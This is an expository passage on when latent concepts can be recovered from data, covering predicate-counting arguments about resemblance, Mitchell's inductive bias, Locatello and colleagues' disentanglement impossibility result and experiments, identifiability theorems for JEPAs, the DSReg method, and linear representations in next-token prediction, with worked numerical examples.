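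Any condition divides a white cup, a grey cup and a knife into those that satisfy it and those that don't. If conditions that divide them in the same way count as one predicate, there are eight predicates, one for each selection from the three objects, including the empty selection. Exactly two are true of both cups: "is a cup" and the predicate true of everything. Exactly two are true of both the white cup and the knife: "is a knife or a white cup" and the predicate true of everything. Measured by the number of predicates they share, the white cup resembles the knife as much as it resembles the grey cup.

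The same holds for any number of distinct objects *n*. There are 2ⁿ predicates, and any two objects share 2ⁿ⁻² of them, because a predicate true of both can be either true or false of each of the other *n* − 2 objects. Another 2ⁿ⁻² are true of only the first object, and 2ⁿ⁻² are true of only the second. Every pair therefore shares a third of the predicates that are true of at least one of the two objects.

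Blumson (2022) points out in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* that this conclusion follows from the count only if every predicate corresponds to a property, even "is a knife or a white cup", and resemblance depends only on how many properties two objects share and how many they don't. Since the conclusion is absurd and the count is correct, one of these assumptions must be false.

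Many philosophers deny that every predicate corresponds to a property. Blumson replies that the list is hard to shorten in a principled way. Dropping the predicates that nothing satisfies leaves every pair with the same one-third. Keeping only the most specific predicates, each a complete description of one kind of object, leaves different objects with nothing in common, so all pairs are equally unlike. The philosopher David Armstrong accepted properties joined by "and" but none formed with "or" or "not". Blumson argues that this leaves each object with just one property, which again makes all pairs equally unlike. He proposes keeping every property and weighting it by how natural or important it is.

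Such a weighting is a selection preference, and it doesn't follow from logic alone. Blumson wants "red or orange" to count for more than "yellow or purple" because red things look like orange things. That is reasonable, but it relies on a judgement about which colours are alike.

Comparing objects on a short list of basic features does not avoid the problem, because the result depends on which features are treated as basic. For example, a table might have a white cup on the left and a white plate and a grey knife on the right. If the basic features are colour and position, the knife agrees with the plate on one feature and with the cup on none. Position could be replaced with "matched", which is true of white objects on the left and grey objects on the right. The cup and the knife are matched and the plate is not, so the knife now agrees with the cup on one feature and with the plate on none.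 Both lists contain the same information, since an object's position can be worked out from its colour and whether it is matched. "Matched" seems contrived to people, but nothing in the recordings indicates that it is.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a related point about prediction. He defined an object as "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Until that date, every emerald found to be green is also grue. The observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but they imply different colors for emeralds first examined later. The date in its definition is not enough to rule out "grue", because someone who grew up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" would need a date to define "green". *Epistemological Relativity* (Watanabe, 1986) brought the grue emerald and the ugly duckling under one general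 theorem.

### Rules learned from examples

Labels narrow down which concepts a system could learn from the data, but they don't settle which ones it learns. In *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, Mitchell (1980) argued that a program that only requires its answers to be consistent with the training examples can't classify anything it has not seen.

Suppose every object on the table is a cup or a knife, is white or grey, and is on the left or the right. That makes eight kinds of object. A concept assigns "yes" or "no" to each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible concepts. An unbiased learner starts with all 256 and discards only those that conflict with a labelled example. After labelled examples of five kinds, eight concepts remain, one for each way of labelling the three unseen kinds.

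For any unseen kind, four of these eight concepts give "yes" and four give "no". Each concept that gives "yes" for grey knives on the right can be paired with one that gives "no" for them and is otherwise identical, and both fit the examples. More examples don't settle the kinds that are still unseen. Even after seven kinds, two concepts remain, and they disagree about the eighth. The learner can classify only the kinds it has seen, which amounts to memorising a list.

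A learner that considers fewer concepts can generalise, but how it generalises depends on which concepts those are. One learner might allow only rules that list required features, such as "white and on the left". For each of the three features, a rule can require one value, require the other or ignore the feature, which makes 27 rules. Another learner might allow only rules about whether an even or an odd number of chosen features is present. If the features are "white", "left" and "cup", there are eight possible sets of chosen features, each with an even and an odd version, which makes 16 rules. The five answers in the table leave each learner with exactly one rule.

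| Kind of object | Answer supplied | "White and on the left" | "Both or neither of white and left" |
|---|---|---|---|
| White cup, left | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| White knife, left | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| White cup, right | No | No | No |
| Grey cup, left | No | No | No |
| Grey knife, left | No | No | No |
| White knife, right | None | No | No |
| Grey cup, right | None | No | Yes |
| Grey knife, right | None | No | Yes |

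Both learners fit the examples perfectly and are now certain about every kind, but they disagree about two of the three unseen kinds. The five answers provide no evidence about which learner is right.

Without labels, even pictures of all eight kinds exclude none of the 256 concepts, because no picture has a label that could contradict a concept. Unlabelled data do contain information about how often each kind of object occurs and what tends to occur together, which this example leaves out. The theorems about latent variables assume that the learner knows these frequencies perfectly.

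### Independent latent variables

Suppose that in a set of pictures of a cup on a table, the cup's position and brightness vary independently. A researcher might train a network to explain the pictures with two independent numbers, hoping that one will be position and the other brightness. This is the idea behind independent component analysis, a statistical method for separating mixed signals, such as two voices recorded by two microphones. It works when the signals add up linearly and don't follow a bell curve. In 1999, Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed that if the signals can be mixed in any nonlinear way, the mixtures alone don't determine the original signals.

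Any two continuous measurements, such as the height and weight of the objects on the table, can be converted into two independent numbers. One way is to replace each object's height with its percentile among all the objects, and its weight with its percentile among objects of the same height. The new numbers are independent however strongly height and weight were related. Starting with weight instead generally gives a different independent pair, so independence alone can't identify which pair, if either, corresponds to the variables that produced the objects.

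Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a version of this result for disentangled representations, in which a change in one latent variable changes only one number. The easiest case has two independent latent variables, *z₁* for position and *z₂* for brightness, each following a standard bell curve. Their joint density is

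*p*(*z₁*, *z₂*) = (1/2π) exp(−(*z₁*² + *z₂*²)/2)

The density depends only on the distance from the centre, so it looks the same from every angle. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new variables:

*u₁* = (*z₁* + *z₂*)/√2  and  *u₂* = (*z₂* − *z₁*)/√2

Each has variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. For variables that jointly follow a bell curve, zero covariance means independence, so *u₁* and *u₂* have the same joint distribution as *z₁* and *z₂*.

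Suppose a decoder turns position and brightness into a picture. A second decoder can take *u₁* and *u₂*, undo the rotation and pass the result to the original decoder. The two models produce the same pictures with the same probabilities, but their variables mean different things. In the rotated model, raising *u₁* by 1 with *u₂* fixed raises *z₁* and *z₂* by 0.71 each, so the cup moves right and gets brighter. Almost any other angle would also mix the variables, so infinitely many models fit the pictures equally well.

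Bell curves are a special case because they look the same after rotation. If position and brightness were each spread evenly between 0 and 1, their joint distribution would be a square, and a rotated square has its corners in the wrong places. Locatello and colleagues get around this in four steps that work for any independent variables with a density:

1. Replace each variable with its percentile, which is evenly spread between 0 and 1.
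2. Convert each percentile to the matching value on a standard bell curve.
3. Rotate or reflect the result so that every new variable depends on every old one.
4. Convert back to percentiles, and from those to the original distributions.

A cup at position 0.84 with brightness 0.50 becomes (1, 0) on the bell curves. Rotation by 45 degrees gives (0.71, −0.71), and converting back gives the new variables (0.76, 0.24). Moving the cup to position 0.50 without changing its brightness changes both new variables, to (0.50, 0.50). Over all cups, the new variables are still independent and evenly spread, so no statistic of the pictures reveals the substitution.

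Any method that learns only from the pictures faces this ambiguity. If its representation separates position from brightness, the same representation mixes the variables of the rotated model, and the pictures give no reason to treat position and brightness as the true pair. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, stress that even infinite data would not resolve the ambiguity. They contrast this with learning from labels, where even a simple method that copies the labels of the nearest examples approaches the best possible accuracy as examples accumulate.

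The theorem requires at least two latent variables and covers only variables that are independent of each other, although the researchers expect a similar result for dependent ones. Its standard of success is also strict. A network that learned *u₁* and *u₂* in the bell-curve case would fail because neither number alone gives the position, even though the two together keep all the information about it.

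### Different explanations of one sensor

A rotation changes the meaning of the variables but keeps their number and distribution. Squires and Ravikumar show that models can also differ in how common each concept is and how reliably it shows up in the data. In the example of the bright-or-dull sensor, knives could make up half of the objects or a quarter.

These are two members of a larger family. Suppose knives are always bright and make up a share *q* of the objects, with *q* no greater than one half. If a share *r* of the cups is bright, the sensor gives "bright" half the time whenever

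*q* + (1 − *q*)*r* = ½

By Bayes' rule, the probability that a bright object is a knife is *q* divided by ½, or 2*q*.

| Knives among all objects | Bright cups among all cups | "Bright" readings | Probability that a bright object is a knife |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| 25% | 33% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 44% | 50% | 20% |
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The sensor's readings are compatible with any probability from 0 to 100%. If an engineer used "bright" to flag knives and the sensor flagged 1,000 objects, anywhere from none to all of them could be knives. Renaming the concepts doesn't make the models agree, because one of them assigns every reading to a single concept and another leaves half the readings uncertain.

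Squires and Ravikumar describe the difference between their two models as a trade-off between explanations of randomness. In the model with 50% knives, all the variation in the readings comes from differences in the kind of object, while in the model with 25% knives, some of it comes from a noisy link between the kind of object and the reading. Anyone who knew how noisy that link was could calculate the share of knives, but the noise level can't be calculated from the readings. One of these models is a blurred version of the other, but Squires and Ravikumar also construct pairs of models that fit the same data without being related in this way.

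### An experiment with 12,000 models

Locatello and colleagues also tested six leading disentanglement methods of the time in practice. All were VAEs with an additional or modified penalty meant to separate the latent variables. The best known, β-VAE, multiplies the usual penalty on information by a factor *β*. The researchers trained each method at six penalty strengths on seven data sets with 50 random seeds, the numbers that fix a network's starting weights and other random choices, for a total of 12,600 models. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) extended the study to an eighth data set, photographs of a robotic arm, and brought the total to more than 14,000 models.

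The data sets showed things like simple shapes, toys and cars. The researchers knew the latent variables behind each picture, so they could score how well each model separated those variables. The 2019 study used six scores. One of them, the mutual information gap, compares the two numbers in the representation that are most informative about a latent variable. It subtracts the information the second most informative number provides from the information the most informative one provides. A model with one number for position and another for brightness gets a high score. The 45-degree rotation gets zero, because *u₁* and *u₂* are equally informative about position.

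Locatello and colleagues found that the choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and they attribute the remaining 41% to the random seed. In many cases, a model with a poor penalty strength and a lucky seed beat one with a good penalty strength and an unlucky seed.

This would be a minor problem if researchers could pick out the good models afterwards. Locatello and colleagues tried to do so without labels, but found no clear relationship between disentanglement scores and quantities such as the reconstruction error and the VAE loss. They also chose a method and penalty strength on a data set with known latent variables, applied that choice to another data set, and compared the result with a randomly selected model.

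| Where they applied the chosen setting | Trials in which it did at least as well as a random model |
|---|---|
| Same data set, same score, new seed | 80.7% |
| Same data set, different score | 62.6% |
| Different data set, same score | 59.3% |
| Different data set, different score | 54.9% |

Picking at random should score near 50% in this comparison, which is about the same as the result in the last row. Knowledge of the latent variables helped most on the data set and score used to obtain it, and much less on others. Even with a good setting, it was still unclear which seed to keep.

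The theorem is about learners guided only by the data. All six methods also had strong preferences, so these results do not confirm it. Some of their models did separate the variables well, but the preferences were not strong enough, or not well enough matched to the pictures, to produce a good result reliably. Better preferences might have succeeded. The researchers also fixed the six penalty strengths in advance, so some methods might have done better with different strengths.

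The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because it tested small VAEs on simple pictures and provides no direct evidence about DINOv3 or a language model. It also left the practical value of disentanglement in doubt, since higher scores did not reliably reduce the number of labelled examples a classifier needed. Locatello and colleagues warned that this might change with models that separate the variables better. Their 2020 commentary cites later studies that found benefits for fairness and visual reasoning. It also mentions a proposed method for selecting models by their stability, without labels. This method adds another preference, for concepts that reappear when the training is repeated.

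### Real data and real networks

The theorems cover arbitrary worlds and arbitrary learners, and one could object that real data and real networks aren't arbitrary. Nobody trains a network that gives all 256 concepts equal standing or weights "is a knife or a white cup" as heavily as "is a cup". Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that real data may have structure the theorem ignores, and that suitable preferences may be enough to find the right variables in practice. The theorems therefore don't rule out recovering a latent variable by training without labels. Mikulasch and Zenke's model recovered the position of a moving dot, and the Othello model encoded the board.

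The rotated cup shows how a real network can favour one solution even when the data fit both equally well. Suppose a VAE's encoder can determine the cup's position to within a standard deviation of 0.1 and its brightness to within 0.5, with independent errors. After the 45-degree rotation, the errors in *u₁* and *u₂* have a covariance of (0.5² − 0.1²)/2 = 0.12. An encoder that outputs a separate bell curve for each number can't represent this covariance. The rotated solution therefore has a higher loss, even though its decoder produces the same pictures, so the VAE would favour position and brightness.

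That result depends on the pictures. If the encoder could determine position and brightness equally precisely, the covariance would be zero and both solutions would have the same loss. If the pictures changed most sharply along a mixture of position and brightness, the same encoder would favour the mixture. Engineers chose separate bell curves largely because they are easy to compute, and whether they lead to the right variables depends on how the pictures were produced. Gradient descent, which adjusts the network's weights, also makes some solutions more likely than others.

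Real data can also be richer than the theorems assume. In a video of somebody sliding a cup across the table, position changes from frame to frame and brightness stays the same. In the rotated model, *u₁* and *u₂* always change together. The video therefore gives a learner that assumes latent variables change independently over time a reason to reject the rotated model, which more still pictures would not. Independent change over time is one of several assumptions that can restore uniqueness.

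But new data can leave new ties between models. Suppose the engineer adds a scale to the brightness sensor and finds that half the bright objects are heavy and half are light. This rules out the model in which all bright objects are knives of the same weight, but not one in which some knives are heavy and others are light. The engineer still can't be sure that any of the bright objects are cups.

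If two sets of concepts give every possible observation the same probability, more observations of the same kind can't favour either set, and a criterion that depends only on how well the model fits can't rank them. Some other preference has to break the tie, and a low loss is no evidence that the model has learned the latent variables that produced the data. Locatello and colleagues say that assumptions are therefore needed about both the model and the data. The model must favour some solutions, and the data must come from a world in which those solutions are the right ones.

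Data can still rule out most candidate concepts. Five labelled examples reduced 256 concepts to eight, and pictures of cups rule out any model that never produces cups. How much a tie among the remaining candidates matters depends on what someone wants to do with the concepts. In the bell-curve example, an engineer with some labelled pictures could train a linear probe on the rotated representation and read off the position exactly, as (*u₁* − *u₂*)/√2, so the rotation would be harmless for monitoring the cup's position. But an engineer without labels who took *u₁* to be brightness and raised it would also move the cup.

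Labels would help less with the sensor. The engineer could check a sample of bright objects by hand and learn that half are knives, which would show which model is right. But every bright object produces the same reading, so no probe on that reading could identify the knives.

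## Assumptions under which the underlying variables can be recovered

A learner that assumes only that the latent variables are independent can't find them from pictures alone. It sometimes can if it makes further assumptions, for example about how the variables change from one video frame to the next. Latent variables are identifiable if every solution that meets the training criterion recovers them, up to a stated ambiguity. This ambiguity determines what someone can do with the result.

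### What each ambiguity permits

Suppose a table holds one cup and one knife, and the latent variables are their positions, *z₁* for the cup and *z₂* for the knife, each scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that has to slide the cup to the left without moving the knife. A network that outputs two numbers could recover the positions in several senses.

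| What remains unknown | Example of the two numbers | What a user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Any invertible distortion | Any function of *z₁* and *z₂* that loses nothing | Tell arrangements apart; read the cup's position with a flexible probe and many labelled pictures |
| Linear mixing | 2*z₁* + *z₂* and *z₁* + *z₂* | Read the cup's position with a linear probe and a few labelled pictures |
| Rotation or reflection | (*z₁* + *z₂*)/√2 and (*z₂* − *z₁*)/√2 | Also measure how far apart two arrangements are, and move the cup along its probe's direction |
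| Order and sign | −*z₂* and *z₁* | Move the cup by changing one number, after finding out which one |

If the recovered variables are still linearly mixed, a linear probe can read each one, but steering with the probe's weights can change other variables too. In the table's example, the first number minus the second gives the cup's position, so a linear probe for the cup has the weights (1, −1). An engineer might try to move the cup by adding (1, −1) to the vector. Undoing the mixture shows that this moves the cup by 2 but also moves the knife by −3. If only a rotation remains, adding the probe's weights moves the cup without moving the knife, because the weights that read the cup's position also form the direction that changes it alone.

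When only the order and signs of the recovered numbers remain unknown, nobody needs a probe to separate the cup from the knife, but someone still has to find out what each number represents. Some theorems also leave each number's scale distorted in its own way, so the number for the cup preserves the order of its positions but not the distances between them.

### Where the extra information comes from

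Proofs that the underlying variables can be recovered rely on some extra fact that a mixed solution would contradict. Zheng and colleagues review the main sources of such facts. The 45-degree rotation in the table, with its two numbers again called *u₁* and *u₂*, is a convenient test case.

Observations over time can supply the missing information. Suppose the cup's position has a correlation of 0.9 from one frame to the next, the knife's has a correlation of 0.5, and the two change independently. The covariance between *u₁* in one frame and *u₂* in the next is then (0.5 − 0.9)/2 = −0.2. One rotated variable therefore helps to predict the other, so a learner that assumes independent change can reject the rotated pair. If both correlations were 0.9, this covariance would be zero and the learner could not reject the rotated pair in this way.

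An auxiliary variable is a recorded fact about each example, such as the time of day, that changes how the latent variables are distributed. Suppose the variance of the cup's position is 4 at breakfast and 1 at dinner, and the variance of the knife's position is 1 at breakfast and 4 at dinner. The rotated variables then have a covariance of −1.5 at breakfast and 1.5 at dinner. These covariances cancel over the whole day, so only a learner given the time of each picture can detect the mixture.

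Paired views share some latent variables and differ in others. Training on pictures paired with altered copies can recover the shared variables as a group, separate from those the alterations change, but it doesn't separate the variables within the group. For example, if the pictures show a cup and a knife and the copies are recoloured, training could separate the objects' positions from their colours but still leave the two positions mixed together.

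Pairs of observations taken before and after an action make it easier to isolate a variable. If a robot pushes a cup and touches nothing else, the parts of the representation that change are those that encode the cup. Many theorems in causal representation learning, which tries to recover latent variables that influence one another, rely on such interventions.

Comparing classes requires someone to sort the examples into classes, but not to say what distinguishes the classes. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) studies data in which every example has an observed class and each class involves only some of the latent variables. Sharks might involve "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", and turtles "shell" and "ocean". The learner fits a model that reproduces the distribution of each class and has no more links between classes and variables than the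 true process. If the classes' effects also vary enough across examples, the model separates the variables that only sharks involve from all those that turtles involve, and vice versa. Comparing sharks with turtles therefore isolates "shell" but may leave "predator" and "sleek body" mixed together. Only a class that involves one without the other could separate them.

If the classes vary enough, the result extends to every variable that depends on class, up to the order of the variables and a distortion of each one's scale. It assumes no particular distribution, and it can hold for some variables when the conditions fail for others, which is useful because real classes seldom differ in every respect. But a class such as "shark" is a label, so this is closer to learning from paired data than from raw recordings, unless the class is something a camera records automatically, such as its location.

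Sparsity is the assumption that each latent variable affects only part of what the sensors record. A solution that mixes the latent variables therefore needs more connections than one that keeps them separate. Sparse autoencoders rely on a different kind of sparsity, in which only a few concepts are active in any one input.

### A theorem for JEPAs

Many of the earlier proofs apply to models that reconstruct the data or estimate its probability, and a JEPA does neither. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) proved what they describe as the first identifiability result for JEPAs. Like LeVJEPA, LeJEPA brings the vectors of related views together and uses the SIGReg penalty to keep their overall distribution close to Gaussian.

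The theorem assumes a world in which every latent variable follows a standard bell curve, independently of the others, and the second view comes from the first by

*z′* = *ρz* + √(1 − *ρ*²)*η*

where *η* is fresh Gaussian noise and the correlation *ρ*, between 0 and 1, is the same for every variable. With *ρ* = 0.9, a cup one unit to the right of centre is on average 0.9 units to the right in the second view, with a standard deviation of 0.44. An unknown and possibly very nonlinear process then turns the latent variables into pixels. If *h* stands for the whole path from the *N* latent variables through the pixels to a representation of *N* numbers, training solves

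minimise E‖*h*(*z′*) − *h*(*z*)‖², where *h*(*z*) follows a standard Gaussian distribution

The constraint fixes the variance of every learned number at 1, so the loss equals 2*N* minus twice the sum of each number's correlation between the two views. Training therefore favors the features that stay most similar between views.

Linear features win this contest. Any feature of a Gaussian variable is a sum of a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, built from what mathematicians call Hermite polynomials. These parts are uncorrelated with each other, and the part of degree *d* has a correlation of *ρᵈ* between the views. With *ρ* = 0.9:

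| Feature | Correlation between views | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, *z* | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Quadratic, (*z*² − 1)/√2 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Cubic | 0.729 | 0.542 |
| Half the variance linear, half quadratic | 0.855 | 0.29 |

Any nonlinearity lowers the correlation, so the best representation is linear. The Gaussian constraint forces the linear map to be a rotation or reflection, *h*(*z*) = *Qz*. Training can't determine which one, because a 45-degree mixture of two variables that each have correlation 0.9 also has correlation 0.9.

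The assumption that all variables share one correlation between views is important. Suppose the cup's position had a correlation of 0.99 and its brightness 0.9. The quadratic feature of position would then have a correlation of 0.98, which is still higher than that of brightness. If training required only that features be uncorrelated and have equal variance, both numbers could encode position and neither would encode brightness.

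Klindt and colleagues also proved a converse for a wider class of worlds, in which the latent variables are independent, both views have the same distribution, and each new value is some function of the old one plus independent noise. If training with uncorrelated features of equal variance always leads to a linear solution in such a world, the latent variables must be Gaussian. For other distributions, the most predictable feature preserves the order of a variable's values but distorts their scale.

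Suppose a cup drifts in tiny random steps between the two ends of a table and is equally likely to be anywhere. The most predictable feature of its position *x*, which runs from 0 to 1, is half a cosine wave, cos(π*x*). Moving the cup from 0 to 0.25 changes this feature by 0.29, but moving it the same distance from 0.25 to 0.5 changes it by 0.71. The most predictable feature is guaranteed to be a linear function of the underlying variable only if that variable has a Gaussian distribution, which is the one distribution that makes separation impossible in linear independent component analysis.

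Real training never reaches the exact minimum, so the researchers also bounded the error. Let *δ* be the amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum, and *ε* the distance between the covariance matrix of the learned numbers and the ideal one. With *D* = *δ*/(2*ρ*(1 − *ρ*)), there is a rotation *Q* for which

E‖*h*(*z*) − *Qz*‖² ≤ *D* + (*ε* + *D*)²

For two latent variables and *ρ* = 0.9, the minimum loss is 0.4 and 2*ρ*(1 − *ρ*) is 0.18. A loss of 0.409 gives *δ* = 0.009 and *D* = 0.05. If *ε* is also 0.05, the bound is 0.05 + 0.1² = 0.06, which is 3% of the two variables' total variance of 2. The bound loosens quickly as the loss rises. With the same *ε*, a loss of 0.49 gives *D* = 0.5 and a bound of about 0.80, or 40% of the variance.

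By a further theorem, if the learned numbers differ from the true variables only by a rotation, and the cost of a plan doesn't change under rotation, planning with either gives the same actions and cost. "Reach the arrangement in this picture by the shortest path" has such a cost. "Move the cup but treat any movement of the knife as ten times worse" doesn't, because it requires knowing which direction corresponds to the knife. The researchers checked all four proofs with the Lean proof assistant, although they entered some standard results as axioms instead of proving them in Lean.

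### How the theorem fares in experiments

Klindt and colleagues began with artificial worlds whose latent variables they knew. In two dimensions, they bent the plane of latent variables in four ways, one of which twisted it into a spiral. This twist leaves a Gaussian distribution unchanged, so a network could satisfy the Gaussian constraint without undoing the twist. When they also trained with the alignment loss, the network recovered the plane up to a rotation.

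The researchers then increased the number of latent variables. A linear readout from LeJEPA's representation recovered up to 2,048 variables with *R*² above 0.999, compared with 0.73 to 0.78 for a readout straight from the observations. VICReg did equally well. InfoNCE fell to between 0.57 and 0.73 with 64 or more variables, which the researchers attribute to a fixed setting in its similarity measure rather than to the objective itself. With 4,096 variables, LeJEPA reached only 0.66 at a batch size of 256, but again exceeded 0.999 at a batch size of 1,024. The encoder used the same kind of layers as the scrambling process, run in reverse, so that a weak encoder could not be the reason for any failure. These conditions are nearly ideal, because nobody can match an encoder in this way to the optics of a real scene such as a kitchen.

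A simulated robot arm with two joints was a harder test, because the network received only pictures. When the researchers drew the joint angles from a Gaussian distribution, *R*² rose from 0.67 at *ρ* = 0.3 to 0.95 at *ρ* = 0.9 and above. *R*² was probably lower at small *ρ* because weakly related views gave the network too little to learn from. The error bound doesn't explain the rise, since 2*ρ*(1 − *ρ*) is largest at *ρ* = 0.5.

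They also took pairs of frames from recordings of a trained controller moving the same arm. With consecutive frames, a linear readout reached an *R*² of 0.71 for the shoulder and about zero for the wrist. With frames eight steps apart, it reached 0.80 and 0.78. The arm and the rendering had not changed, so the lower scores came from the poses the controller visited and how quickly it moved between them. The wrist angles were far from Gaussian, the two joints changed at different rates, and some angles passed a half-turn and wrapped around, so the experiment can't show which violated assumption lowered the scores most. The results suggest that a robot trained on its own purposeful behaviour may learn a more distorted picture of its body than one trained on random movement.

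The distortion also affected planning. The researchers drew a straight line between the representations of a start picture and a goal picture, then found the real pictures whose representations were closest to it. Over 30 pairs, the arm's path was statistically indistinguishable from the ideal one when the network was trained on Gaussian poses, but longer when it was trained on the controller's recordings.

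Several experiments deliberately departed from the theorem's assumptions. In a world with eight latent variables, a representation of four numbers recovered about half of the total variance (*R*² = 0.49). It kept a four-dimensional part of the latent space nearly intact and lost the rest, so an engineer who chose too small a representation might find some variables perfectly readable and others missing. Sixteen numbers worked as well as eight in that world, but in the spiral world the extra numbers encoded nonlinear functions of the latent variables. Adding a predictor, which many JEPAs have and LeJEPA lacks, hardly affected recovery (0.987 to 0.988, compared with 0.989 without one).

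Natural photographs have no known latent variables, so the researchers tested a consequence of the theory, that linear probes should be able to predict properties people had annotated in ImageNet pictures, such as pose, colour and pattern. Averaged over nine properties, where guessing gives 50%, probe accuracy was 67.7% for LeJEPA. With the same network and training pictures, it was 58.9% for DINO and 62.8% for iBOT, while a network with random weights reached 54.5%. LeJEPA also scored higher than DINOv2 (65.6%) and DINOv3 (64.5%), which were trained on far more data. The comparison used LeJEPA's own 64-number output but reduced the other models' outputs to 64 principal components, which may have discarded useful information. Even for LeJEPA, accuracy on "pose" and "background" was only about 60%. LeJEPA's higher average accuracy is consistent with the theory, but it could have other explanations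 and falls far short of recovery with an *R*² of 0.999.

### Removing the last rotation

The remaining rotation doesn't change the distribution of the learned numbers, so no test of that distribution can detect it. Comparing pairs of views doesn't help either if every variable has the same correlation between views. Zheng and colleagues therefore look at how the pictures depend on the learned numbers.

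A latent variable's dependency footprint is the set of observed quantities it affects. For example, in a camera with five pixels, a cup's position might affect pixels 1 to 3. Rotating two latent variables by 45 degrees produces two mixed variables, each of which affects every pixel that either original variable affects, so the number of links between variables and pixels usually goes up.

| Second latent variable | Pixels it affects | Links when separate | Links when mixed |
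|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the knife | 3 to 5 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| Brightness of a lamp over the table | 1 to 5 | 3 + 5 = 8 | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| A variable with the cup's own footprint | 1 to 3 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 3 + 3 = 6 |

Choosing the rotation with the fewest links separates the cup from the knife and from the lamp, but it can't separate two variables with the same footprint. The theorem therefore requires every pair of footprints to differ by at least one pixel. Earlier conditions of this type ruled out cases like the lamp, whose footprint contains the cup's. The theorem also requires that mixing different variables doesn't make their effects on a pixel cancel out. This requirement can fail if every pixel is an exactly linear function of the latent variables, but in the researchers' tests a nonlinear share of about 10% was enough to restore good recovery.

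Their method, DSReg, runs on a representation that has already been trained:

1. Rescale the learned numbers so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance.
2. Pick a set of examples and, around each, use its nearest neighbours to estimate how much each pixel changes with each learned number.
3. Search for the rotation that makes the sum of the absolute sizes of these effects as small as possible.

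The sum of the effects' absolute sizes serves as a substitute for the number of links, which is harder to minimise. A 45-degree rotation turns an effect of size 1 on one number into two effects of about 0.71, which raises the sum from 1 to about 1.41. Even when the effects were known exactly, minimising the sum sometimes selected a rotation that slightly mixed the variables. Choosing the rotation with the fewest links recovers the right variables only if the world satisfies the footprint condition.

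To score the results, the researchers matched each latent variable with a different learned number and averaged the absolute correlations. A perfect separation scores 1, and a 45-degree mixture of two variables scores 0.71. The researchers used networks trained on rendered pictures of coloured patches, objects moving in separate lanes, and 3DShapes scenes, in which a single object stands in a room.

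| Pictures | Linear readout of all variables, *R*² | One-to-one score before | One-to-one score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured patches | 0.918 | 0.625 | 0.958 |
| Moving objects | 0.924 | 0.591 | 0.961 |
| 3DShapes | 0.861 | 0.640 | 0.921 |

The linear readout is the same before and after the rotation, since a rotation loses no information. DSReg is therefore no help to someone who has plenty of labels and only wants to read the variables, but it can help a lot when labels are scarce. When the researchers used a handful of labelled pictures to choose a single number for each latent variable, the *R*² for reading out the coloured patches rose from −0.08, which is worse than always guessing the average, to 0.88.

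Control and monitoring improved less. For networks trained on pictures, the error of a simple controller limited to a few of the learned numbers fell from 0.63 to 0.52. A detector of physically implausible changes, already nearly perfect, improved from 0.995 to 0.999. The method also depends on the stage before it. On dSprites, a set of simple moving shapes, the linear readout reached only about 0.53, and the one-to-one score after DSReg was about 0.60.

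As Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, all these tests used simulated or rendered scenes. Some of the scenes suit the method because their objects move in separate lanes and so have different footprints. On an ordinary table, people can put the cup and the knife anywhere, so over many pictures both positions affect every pixel of the table. Their footprints then coincide, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the two positions can be separated. The practical method might still separate them, because it estimates the effects around one picture at a time, and in any single picture the cup and the knife occupy different pixels. Concepts such as "fragile" or "belongs to a guest" may have no characteristic set of pixels.

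### Next-token prediction

A language model turns the context *x* into a vector *f*(*x*) in its last layer, multiplies it by a vector *g*(*y*) for each possible next token *y*, and converts the products into probabilities:

*p*(*y* | *x*) = exp(*f*(*x*)·*g*(*y*)) / Σⱼ exp(*f*(*x*)·*g*(*yⱼ*))

Multiplying every context vector by an invertible matrix, and every token vector by the inverse of that matrix's transpose, leaves all the dot products between them unchanged. The predictions can therefore determine the context vectors at best up to an invertible linear transformation.

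Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, ask what those vectors contain. They assume that a set of discrete latent variables *c*, such as topic, tense and sentiment, produces both the context and the next token, and that the two are independent once *c* is known. The variables may influence each other in any way. Under further conditions, the last-layer vector is approximately

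*f*(*x*) ≈ *A*[log *p*(*c* = *cᵢ* | *x*)]ᵢ + *b*

The brackets contain one entry for each combination of values of the latent variables, and each entry is the log-probability of that combination given the context. If the only latent variable is whether a text is French or English, the French entry minus the English entry is the log-odds of French. The log-odds are 2.2 when the context makes French 90% likely and 4.6 when it makes French 99% likely. A linear probe could recover the log-odds from the vector, and the difference between the vectors of two texts that differ only in language could serve as a steering direction. The theorem gives one explanation of why linear probes and steering work on language models.

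It rests on several assumptions:

- The model's predictions match the true probabilities of the next token exactly, which requires unlimited data, a flexible enough network and perfect optimisation.
- There are enough tokens with sufficiently different output vectors. For a last layer of 4,096 numbers, this means 4,097 reference tokens.
- The context and the next token together almost determine the latent variables.
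- Exchanging one reference token for another changes the probabilities of the latent variables very little.

Liu and colleagues defend the last condition by noting that one concept can produce many different tokens. The condition is plausible for a few interchangeable words but harder to accept for thousands of reference tokens, since words such as "left" and "right", or "not" and "very", are strong evidence about what a text means.

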